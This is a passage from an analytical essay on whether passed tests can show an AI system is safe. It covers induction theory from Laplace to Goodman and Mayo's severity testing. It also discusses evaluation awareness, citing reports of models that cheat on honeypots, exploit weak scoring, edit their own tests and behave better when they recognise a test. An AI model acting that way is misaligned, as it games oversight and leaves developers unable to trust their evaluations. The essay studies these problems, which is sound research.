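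The post also cites evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of English questions also follow instructions about programming and in other languages. The post also notes that most people still want children, in reply to Yudkowsky's frequent comparison of AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but did not stop them from inventing contraception.

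Critics of this plan deny that small steps remove the problem. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that continuous change "does not change the need to generalize" from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Even if capability grows slowly, some system will be the first to have a real chance to take over. A commenter on the optimistic post objects that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. A program can catch a model that edits its own tests, but checking whether alignment research is sound is much harder.

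Gradual development makes each gap smaller, but it also creates many of them. If each of 20 successive generations had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its trustworthiness, the last would be trustworthy with a probability of about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent per generation, it falls to 36 per cent. The model is crude, since checks between generations could catch some errors, but the result depends heavily on a number that neither side has established. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later posts, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, similarly argues that the disagreement is about how much transfers from earlier systems to later ones, and that Yudkowsky's arguments don't establish how much does. Good behaviour in today's systems doesn't settle the question either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of an internal document at Anthropic,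 rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved.

### When there is no second attempt

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* he writes that if people had unlimited attempts at aligning a superintelligence, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. His pessimism therefore depends much more on the consequences of failure than on the inability of passed tests to prove safety.

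The post on irretrievability, from May 2026, defends this premise with examples from space flight. NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years, could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not correct the error. Similarly, developers can retrain a misbehaving model or switch it off only if the failure leaves them able to do so.

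One objection is that developers have caught and repaired many failures in AI systems, and that many mistakes with a superintelligence would not kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that some mistakes are survivable, but compares the problem to a war, which a country can win after losing a battle but may not get to fight again if it loses. France spent years fortifying its borders based on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected to have days to respond. By the time they learned their mistake, it was too late to rebuild the defences.

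Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that early failures would make people cautious enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the book's supplement, they argue that an AI system able to kill everyone is not the kind that makes clumsy mistakes beforehand. They expect AI systems' escape attempts to become gradually more competent, so that each new attempt seems familiar.

The record of repaired failures is good evidence that developers can correct AI systems too weak to resist, but much weaker evidence that they could correct systems able to resist. Nobody would survive to record a failure that killed everyone, so the record would contain no such failure however large the risk is. To show that the danger is real, Yudkowsky therefore needs other evidence, namely that an AI system could disable people's means of correcting it before they reacted. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability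 of Artificial Intelligence* limits the premise to a particular case, citing the view that people get one chance at controlling a superintelligence that improves itself but may get several at easier control problems.

The argument depends on both the claim about unrepresentative tests and the claim about irreparable failure. If tests closely resembled the situations that matter, a long run of passes would be valuable evidence even without a second chance. Misleading tests would still do harm if people could always repair the damage, but developers would learn something from each failure.

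### Does *The Alignment Trap* prove that safe AI is impossible?

Yao tries to replace these uncertain predictions with a mathematical argument that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The main assumptions are that an AI system is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if it never causes a catastrophe on any input. Yao also assumes that more errors never mean less risk, and that society tolerates less risk as systems grow more powerful.

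One claim is that a single unlearnable safety rule leaves the set of safe systems with zero volume. A rule is unlearnable in this sense if it depends on real-world context missing from the training data. Each possible setting of a neural network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A set with zero volume in that space is like a line on a sheet of paper, which has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of falling on it.

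Yao states this claim in the plain-language summary, but unlearnable rules do not appear in the theorem behind it. The training data affects which settings training reaches, but not how many settings are safe. A network that refuses every request can satisfy a rule about dangerous instructions without having learned it.

The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. According to the theorem, the parameter settings that are safe with a margin of at least ε have zero volume. In the proof, Yao takes one such setting and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the margin below ε. An arbitrarily small change can do this only if the margin was exactly ε. If the margin was larger, sufficiently small changes in any direction leave it above ε because, as Yao accepts, the margin varies continuously with the parameters. The setting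 therefore lies inside a small region of safe settings, which has positive volume.

A network with one unit is enough to show this. It takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, wx + b), and the safety rule is that the output must never exceed 1. With w and b both at zero, the output is always zero. If w and b each vary by up to 0.4 in either direction, the output never exceeds 0.8. Those settings form a square with an area of 0.64, and all of them are safe by a margin of at least 0.2.

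Yao's own simulation is also evidence against applying the zero-volume result to practical safety. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, without any training, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. If such policies had zero volume, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Yao claims that the theorem extends to systems with a small permitted error rate, but the proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

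Yao also states a theorem that training will almost never reach the safe set. The theorem rests on simply assuming that the set is thin and treating training as a generic path that nothing steers towards it. But training is a directed search. For example, a program that repeatedly adjusts w and b to reduce w² + b² gets as close as you like to the single point where both are zero, though a random path would almost certainly miss it.

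Yao has a stronger argument that no fast method can check every system for perfect safety. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a system that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a coNP-complete problem, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve it for all formulas. The proof covers permitted error rates below 2^−m, the share of inputs that a single failure represents. With 30 variables, 2^−m is already less than one in a billion, the failure rate Yao expects society to demand, and it halves with each added variable. The proof therefore does not show that checking for that rate is hard for systems with 30 or more variables.

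All the theorems rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well, yet to teach a model those rules they would need examples covering every context, which requires already knowing all the rules. But models can learn from incomplete examples, as they do when they learn to write grammatical sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. Developers still have no guarantee that a model has learned the right rule for cases it has not seen. Yao's theorem about audits restates the testing asymmetry and does not show how likely a trained model is to pass every test and still fail elsewhere.

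So the conclusion does not follow for practical safety. Yao's own three ways forward include developing highly capable systems whose safety is "statistical rather than provable" and depends on testing and monitoring.

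## Does passing tests make a universal claim more probable?

A statistical case for safety requires passed tests to count as evidence, even though they prove nothing about untested inputs. Whether each pass makes the universal claim a little more probable depends on what the tester assumed before the first test. Those assumptions also determine whether any increase in probability has anything to do with the untested inputs.

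In 1924, the French philosopher Jean Nicod turned the intuition that instances support a law into a rule. Under his rule, a case of F counts in favour of the law "F entails G" if G is present and against it if G is absent. If F is "being an input" and G is "the system handles it safely", every passed test counts in favour of the claim that the system is safe on all inputs.

In the 1940s, Carl Hempel turned Nicod's remark into an exact theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) sets out. In his theory, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis restricted to the cases the evidence mentions. A pass on input *a* entails "safe on *a*", so it confirms "safe on every input". Hempel also held that evidence for a hypothesis confirms everything the hypothesis entails. "Safe on every input" entails "safe on *b*", so the pass on *a* confirms that the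 system is safe on the untested input *b*.

Hempel's theory seems to count too many things as evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so in his theory a green apple confirms that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, a rickety ladder confirms that all of a chatbot's replies are safe, because the ladder is unsafe and is not a reply.

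Hempel's theory doesn't measure how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it cannot distinguish evidence that raises a claim's probability from evidence that makes the claim probable. In a lottery with a million tickets, learning that the winning number is even doubles an even-numbered ticket's chance of winning to one in 500,000, but the ticket will still almost certainly lose.

### Laplace's rule

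In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of successes should raise the probability of another. Suppose a system fails independently on each use at a fixed but unknown rate θ, and the tester starts with a uniform prior, which means considering every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before testing.

A system with failure rate θ passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − θ)^n. Averaged over all the possible rates, that is

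∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^n dθ = 1/(n + 1).

By the same sum, the probability of n + m passes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that the next m uses all pass, given that the first n did:

P(next m all pass | first n all passed) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 passes, the next use will pass with probability 10,001/10,002, or 99.99 per cent. The probability that the next billion uses will all pass is 10,001/1,000,010,001, or about one in 100,000. That is about 10,000 times higher than before any testing, when it was one in a billion, but it is still tiny. A tester would need about 99 billion passes to be 99 per cent confident that the next billion uses will all pass. In general, a system that has passed every test so far has about an even chance of passing the same number again without a failure.

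If n stays fixed while m grows without limit, the probability approaches zero. Under Laplace's assumptions, then, the claim that the system will never fail in an endless series of uses still has probability zero after any finite number of passes.

### Carnap's zero and Hintikka's remedy

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap got the same result of zero when he tried to build a logic of induction. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) treats the degree of confirmation as a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. A degree of 3/4 means that the hypothesis is true in three quarters of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Measuring that share requires giving each possibility a weight, and the choice of weights determines what a tester can learn.

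The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, uses a world with four individuals and one property. If the individuals are four inputs and the property is "the system is safe on this input", there are 16 possible combinations of safe and unsafe. If all 16 have equal weight, the system has a 1/2 chance of being safe on the fourth input, both before any tests and after it has passed on the other three, so a tester who uses these weights learns nothing about untested inputs from test results.

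Carnap preferred to group the combinations by how many inputs are safe, which gives five groups (none to four). Each group gets a weight of 1/5, shared equally among its members. "All four safe" then has probability 1/5. "The first three safe" also includes the combination where only the fourth input is unsafe, which is one of four in its group, so its probability is 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. If the first three inputs pass, the fourth therefore has a (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5 chance of passing, the same as in Laplace's rule.

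With N inputs, the claim that all are safe starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1). Carnap defined probabilities in an infinite domain as the limits of those in larger and larger finite domains, so in an infinite domain the claim starts at zero. Holm (2009) points out in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic* that no finite body of evidence can then raise it, because updating multiplies the starting probability and a multiple of zero is zero. In a finite domain, the starting probability is above zero but may be very close to it. For the 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, 10,000 passes would raise the probability that all are safe to about 10^−496.

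Carnap replied that people who rely on a law need it to hold only in the next case they meet. He proposed measuring support for a law by the probability that the next case will fit it, which he called "instance confirmation". After n passes, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The reply works well for an engineer who needs the laws of mechanics to hold only for the one bridge she is building, but badly for a system that millions of people will use. After 10,000 passes the instance confirmation is 99.99 per cent, but the chance that the next 10,000 uses all pass is only about half.

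However, the zero probability comes from the prior, not the tests. A uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, so any single rate, including exactly zero, has zero probability. In 1966, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a different prior. He first asked which kinds of case exist and gave each answer a probability above zero. For safe and unsafe cases, there are three answers: only safe cases exist, only unsafe cases exist, or both exist.

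A parameter α in Hintikka's system sets how sceptical the tester is of general laws. If Laplace's rule governs the worlds with both kinds, "only safe cases exist" starts at 1/(α + 3) and reaches (n + 1)/(n + α + 2) after n passes. The same 10,000 passes then lead to very different conclusions:

| α | Probability of "only safe cases exist" before testing | After 10,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
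| 0 | 33% | 99.99% |
| 100 | about 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | one in a million | about 1% |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is Carnap's result. α is the number of passes after which a tester gives the law an even chance. The test record does not determine which α the tester should choose.

Even the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because in the worlds with both kinds, high failure rates are as likely as low ones, and 10,000 passes easily eliminate the high ones. Suppose instead that the system either never fails or fails once in a billion uses, and that these are equally likely. After 10,000 passes, the probability that it never fails rises from 50 per cent to about 50.0002 per cent.

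Holm instead uses a correction rule that adjusts the method of prediction itself as evidence comes in. Together with Holm's reinterpretation of probability in infinite domains, this rule gives universal laws a positive prior probability. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing the next test after n passes is 1/(n + 2). These chances shrink, but their sum, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit, so an endless run of passes has probability zero. If the chance of failure were 1/(n + 2)² instead, the sum would be finite, and before the first test the system would have exactly a 50 per cent chance of never failing. To give a law any probability above zero, a tester must therefore assume from the start that the chance of failure may fall quickly as passes accumulate.

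### What Bayes' theorem guarantees

Once the universal claim has a probability above zero, it rises with each pass that was not already certain. Let H be "safe on every input" and E a pass on one of them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

If H is true, the system is sure to pass, so P(E | H) = 1 and the formula reduces to P(H)/P(E). This is greater than P(H) whenever P(H) is above 0 and P(E) is below 1, so a pass makes H more probable. For example, if H has a probability of 10 per cent and the tester expects a pass with probability 95 per cent, the pass raises H to about 10.5 per cent. A pass that was 99.99 per cent probable would raise it only to 10.001 per cent, so a pass can be nearly worthless as evidence. Popper could accept this algebra, but he thought that universal laws have a probability of zero,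 which a pass cannot raise.

A positive prior for H also affects predictions. A tester who gives H a probability of 10 per cent must give at least 10 per cent to any run of passes, however long, because H entails them all. After enough passes, the tester must therefore consider further passes in the series almost certain. But the theorem sets no limit on how many passes this takes, and long before then the system may meet an input on which it fails.

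### A rise that tells nothing about untested inputs

Suppose a system has only 100 possible inputs, and the tester thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of handling each one safely, regardless of how it handles the others. The probability that it is safe on all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After it passes 50 tests, that probability rises to about 61 per cent, but its chance of handling each remaining input safely is still 99 per cent. The universal claim has become more probable only because there are 50 fewer inputs on which the system could fail.

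So Hempel's principle, that evidence for a claim supports everything that follows from it, fails if "supports" means "makes more probable". The 50 passes raise the probability that the system is safe on all 100 inputs, but not the probability that it is safe on input 51, even though the second claim follows from the first. A developer who reports that testing has made a safety claim more probable may have learned nothing about any input outside the test set.

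Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, argued that evidence E can raise the probability of a hypothesis H only through the part of H that E entails. Their proof splits H into two statements that together are equivalent to it, "H or E" and "H or not E". E entails the first. Popper and Miller took the second to contain whatever H adds to E, and they proved that E can never raise its probability.

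In the example with a 10 per cent prior and a 95 per cent chance of a pass, the pass raises the probability of "H or E" from 95 to 100 per cent and lowers that of "H or not E" from 15 to about 10.5 per cent. The gain of 5 points minus the loss of about 4.5 gives the half-point rise in the probability of H. If "H or not E" captures everything in H that goes beyond the evidence, the pass has made that part less probable.

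The algebra is correct, but its meaning is disputed. One defence of the argument treats the rise in the probability of "H or E" as purely deductive support. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* calls this defence naive, citing a 1989 objection by Burke Townsend. The evidence E raises the probability of "H or E" whatever H is, unless "H or E" was already certain, so on this reading E would give deductive support even to a hypothesis it contradicts.

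A more direct problem concerns untested inputs. "Safe on *b*" goes beyond a pass on *a*, but it does not follow from "H or not E", which would also be true if the system failed on both inputs. A fall in the probability of "H or not E" therefore does not show that the pass made *b* less likely to be safe, or even that it failed to support safety on *b*. Under Laplace's prior, one pass raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, so it does support safety on an untested input. In the example with 100 unconnected inputs, a pass gave no such support. The difference comes from the prior, which contains the tester's view of whether behaviour on one input is a guide to behaviour on another.

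### Goodman's riddle

Laplace's and Carnap's rules build in the connection between inputs. Carnap's principle was that inductive logic should "treat all individuals on a par", so only the number of passes matters, not which inputs produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this becomes implausible when the individuals have known features that set them apart. Test inputs often have such features, since they come before the inputs in real use and may look like tests.

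In 1955 Goodman showed that the same observations can fit two generalizations that make conflicting predictions. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines his invented colour, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the chosen time will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

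The green emeralds example also applies to chatbot safety. One hypothesis is that a chatbot is always safe, and the rival is that it is safe until 1 January 2030 and often unsafe afterwards. Both entail that the chatbot passes every test before 2030, so updating on those passes with Bayes' theorem divides both probabilities by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Suppose a tester assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "always safe", 30 per cent to "fails on one input in ten" and 10 per cent to "safe until 2030". Two hundred passes reduce the second probability to almost zero. The probability of "always safe" rises to about 86 per cent (60/70) and stays there however many more tests are passed before 2030. That limit depends on how probable the tester initially thought "safe until 2030" was compared with "always safe".

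Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition is no reason to dismiss it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language people speak. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains this with a second invented colour, "bleen", which swaps green and blue. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is the simple hypothesis, and "all emeralds are green" becomes "grue before 2030 and then bleen afterwards". Aaronson responds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right about emeralds, because people have long experience of which concepts work for describing them.

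Some philosophers have tried to exclude such predicates as unnatural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives water as a counterexample, since it is naturally described as solid below 0 degrees Celsius and liquid above. A model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to escape control would also be following a rule with a threshold, and the threshold alone would not make the rule unnatural.

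Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because they have long used the word in their predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests a deeper reason, that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive, and applies the riddle to deep neural networks. Slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples, can fool these networks because the networks rely on patterns that people cannot make sense of. After a network passes many tests, a tester may describe what it has learned in human terms that do not match the pattern it is using.

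### Arvan's argument that testing can never establish alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, used Goodman's riddle in a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* to argue that nobody can reliably align a large language model. He summarised the argument for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It runs roughly as follows:

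1. A language model can meet an unlimited number of situations, so it could have learned any of an unlimited number of rules.
2. Whatever evidence researchers collect comes from a tiny part of those situations.
3. For every aligned rule that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it equally well.
4. So researchers can never reliably infer that a model has learned an aligned rule.

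Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth only until the first moment of 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and to lie from then on. Both rules fit every observation before that moment. The date has since passed without an AI system taking power, which eliminates the second rule but leaves endless similar rules with later dates. Like Yudkowsky, Arvan adds that no test has covered a model with real power over humanity. He recommends managing AI systems the way societies manage people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

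If step 4 means only that the evidence doesn't entail alignment, it restates the testing asymmetry. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defends the similar but more cautious conclusion that finite behavioural evidence may not single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment. This result rests on two explicit assumptions. The first is that the model's behaviour depends on information correlated with being in an evaluation. The second is that the hypotheses under consideration include some that agree on the tested cases and differ elsewhere. The result doesn't establish how probable those rival hypotheses are.

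Arvan's paper goes further and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is. Counting the possible rules cannot establish this, because the rules need not be equally probable. We can infer that a given lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. With an infinite list of rules, a tester could assign a probability of 99 per cent to "always truthful", 0.5 per cent to "truthful until 2030", 0.25 per cent to "truthful until 2031" and so on, halving each time. The infinitely many misaligned rules would then have a total probability of 1 per cent.

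Even with a finite number of rules, giving them equal weight makes passed tests irrelevant to untested inputs, just as it made three passes irrelevant to a fourth input. If k inputs remain untested and the system can be safe or unsafe on each, 2^k patterns of behaviour fit the record, and only one of these equally weighted patterns is safe throughout. Someone who reasons this way about AI should also expect no help from experience about anything else. The sun has risen every day so far, but infinitely many rules on which it eventually stops rising also fit that record.

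The usual reply to such cases is that simpler rules deserve more weight. Arvan accepts that simpler explanations tend to be right about nature, at least for practical purposes. But he denies that we can safely assume this about language models, because the learning algorithms inside them can have complicated and unintended effects as circumstances change. He also argues that hiding misaligned goals is the best strategy for achieving them, so a misaligned model would probably pass its tests.

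This is a serious answer, but it changes the kind of argument he is making. A proof that covered every system, regardless of how it was trained, would not need to distinguish language models from gravity. If his argument depends on that distinction, it also depends on evidence about which rules training tends to produce, so his conclusion no longer follows from logic alone.

Generalising from data requires preferring some rules to others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) describes an argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that a learner with no preferences beyond fitting its data could only repeat the data. The review adds that at least one generalisation that fits the data gets every new case wrong. So the need for a preference does not show that any particular one is good.

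Learning theory offers one defence of preferring simple rules. There are far fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that fits a great deal of data is unlikely to do so by luck. Philosophers still dispute how strong this defence is. Daniel Herrmann has argued that equally efficient "anti-Occam" methods could favour the most complex rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his analysis omits the parts of the theory that rule out such methods.

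Even if they are right, the standard guarantee covers only new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. Adding "until 2030" to a rule makes it only slightly longer, and both versions fit every case from before 2030 equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that the simplest rule that fits the training data might be the wrong one. For instance, "do what the user needs" and "do what the person rating the answer will approve" lead to the same replies whenever raters judge well. The second may be easier for a model to learn, and it would lead to bad answers wherever raters are easy to fool.

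Knowing how a system came about can be a better guide to which rule it follows than a general preference for simplicity. Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds on another were 1,826,214 to one, but added that they were far higher for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Developers have some comparable knowledge about language models. They know, for example, that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for waiting until an arbitrary date and then starting to lie, which is a reason to give Arvan's calendar rule very little weight. They have no such reason to dismiss the rule "behave well when the situation looks like a test", because a model that follows it could earn as much reward in training as one that always behaves well.

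## When is a passed evaluation good evidence of alignment?

A passed evaluation is stronger evidence of alignment the more likely a misaligned model would have been to fail it. If a misaligned model would behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, then passing a test the model recognises is no evidence of alignment, because an aligned model would pass it too.

### Mayo's severity requirement

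The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo built a theory of evidence on this idea in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In her theory, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it meets two conditions:

1. The result agrees with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

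A claim has passed a severe test when the result agrees with it and the test would probably have given a different result if the claim were false. Suppose a developer claims that a coding agent never deletes files without permission, and runs it on 1,000 tasks in which no file is in its way. A clean record agrees with the claim, but an agent that readily deletes inconvenient files would have had the same record. A clean record on fifty tasks in which deleting a protected file is the quickest way to finish would be much better evidence.

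Popper also wanted severe tests, but he called a test severe when the theory predicts something that would otherwise seem unlikely. Mayo objects that a surprising prediction doesn't guarantee that the test can detect the theory's errors, since a false rival may predict the same result. She also thinks that surviving a severe test is a reason to infer that the error the test was designed to detect is absent, whereas Popper thought it showed only how the theory had performed so far.

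Severity also resembles power, the probability that a statistical test will reject a hypothesis if a particular alternative is true. Power depends only on the plan for the test, whereas severity also depends on the result. For example, a test of the claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of runs might use 300 independent runs and reject the claim after three or more failures. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the test would reject the claim 58 per cent of the time, which is its power against that rate. If the model fails twice, the claim passes with a severity of only 58 per cent. If the model never fails, the severity is 95 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would fail at least once in 95 per cent of such tests.

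Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was before the test. Suppose a training method produces one aligned model in every 1,000, and a test passes every aligned model and fails 95 per cent of the misaligned ones. When a model passes, the claim that it is aligned has passed a severe test, yet the chance that the model is aligned is about 2 per cent. Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and that the share of aligned models in a population does not measure the evidence about a particular model. Her reply is consistent, but someone deciding whether to release the model still needs to know how likely it is to be misaligned.

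Severity is also easier to establish for narrow claims than for general ones. A tester can work out what result a test would give for an agent that deletes protected files, but "misaligned" covers many kinds of model that would produce different results. Mayo accepts this and recommends testing for one specific error at a time. In her example, the eclipse observations of 1919 severely tested Einstein's figure for how much the Sun bends starlight, but not the whole of general relativity. The philosopher Alan Chalmers objected that scientists rely on whole theories, and that Mayo's local tests do not explain why that reliance is justified. Similarly, AI developers can test separately for file deletion and flattery and still know little about a kind of misalignment that nobody has thought of.

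Tests of ability can also be too narrow to support broad claims. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can identify errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

### How far a pass should shift the odds

Bayes' theorem gives a number for the value of a pass. Suppose an aligned model always passes a test and a misaligned model passes it with probability q. Then

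odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × 1/q,

where the odds are the probability that the model is aligned divided by the probability that it is not. If the only possible results are pass and fail, the severity of a pass is 1 − q. The table below starts from even odds.

| q | Factor for each pass | Probability of alignment after one pass | After ten independent passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
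| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | all but one in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a misaligned model's result on one test does not help predict its result on the next. But tests in the same suite often miss the same misaligned models. Suppose half of all misaligned models recognise every test in a suite and pass them all, while the other half fail them all. Each test still has a q of 0.5, and the first pass raises the probability of alignment to 67 per cent. But that pass also rules out every misaligned model the suite could catch, so the other nine passes leave the probability at 67 per cent.

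More generally, if a share s of misaligned models would pass every test of some kind, passing any number of those tests can multiply the odds that a model is aligned by at most 1/s. If s is 5 per cent, the limit is a factor of 20, whether the developer runs a hundred tests or a million. To exceed this limit, the developer needs a test that catches some of the misaligned models that the others miss.

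All these numbers depend on q, which is an average over every kind of misalignment the tester considers possible. Researchers can estimate q for particular flaws by planting them in models and seeing how often a test finds them.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can push q towards 1. Suppose a misaligned model recognises a test with probability r and then behaves well, and fails with probability f when it doesn't recognise the test. It passes with probability

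q = 1 − (1 − r)f.

Suppose a misaligned model always passes a test when it recognises it as a test, and fails half the time when it doesn't. It will pass 50 per cent of the time if it never recognises the test, and 95 per cent of the time if it recognises it nine times in ten.

Developers now treat this as a practical problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone actively tries to make the model misbehave. Its discussion of fixed evaluations covers evaluation awareness and whether results carry over to real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment evaluations reveal about behaviour outside those evaluations.

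Researchers usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks about alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5. Anthropic, by contrast, found that its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did, according to The Information. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

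A drop in remarks about being tested is hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise fewer tests than GPT-5.5 or may recognise as many and mention it less. Some researchers therefore use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal activity. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites probe results in which awareness grew as a power law with model size, so larger models would be harder to test.

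Training also affects models' awareness of being tested. Reasoning about the test situation became more common while OpenAI was training o3 and later models to be more capable, and OpenAI and Apollo Research studied this reasoning in March 2026. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* found a large jump in awareness early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. It also cites a finding by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK's AI Security Institute that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

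Recognising a test weakens the evidence only if it changes what the model does. A small experiment from November 2026, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that it sometimes does. Given a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

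Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across a set of such honeypots. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice thought it exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots made the newer model look more honest than it was. The work took a couple of days and tested the added sentence on one honeypot, so the post rightly calls its findings very tentative.

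In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. They compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised its score substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between evaluations and real use.

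This complicates the odds formula, which assumed that an aligned model always passes. If an aligned model passes with probability p and a misaligned one with probability q, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by p/q, so it is evidence of alignment only if p is greater than q. Suppose aligned models pass 80 per cent of the time because they sometimes misread what the tester wants, while misaligned models that have worked out the test's purpose pass 95 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of alignment from 50 to about 46 per cent.

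One way to lower q is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In deployment simulation, a developer takes conversations from real use and has a new model write its own responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applied this method to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcomes. The method gave informative estimates of how often the models would misbehave after release. It also produced a level of test awareness much closer to that in real traffic than traditional evaluations do. According to OpenAI, models don't seem able to tell the simulated conversations from real ones.

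Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation has to include realistic results from their tools. Past conversations also contain few of the opportunities that only a more capable or more powerful model would have. The method therefore provides better evidence about everyday misbehaviour than about what a model would do with its first real chance to escape control.

### What "normative indistinguishability" means and what it proves

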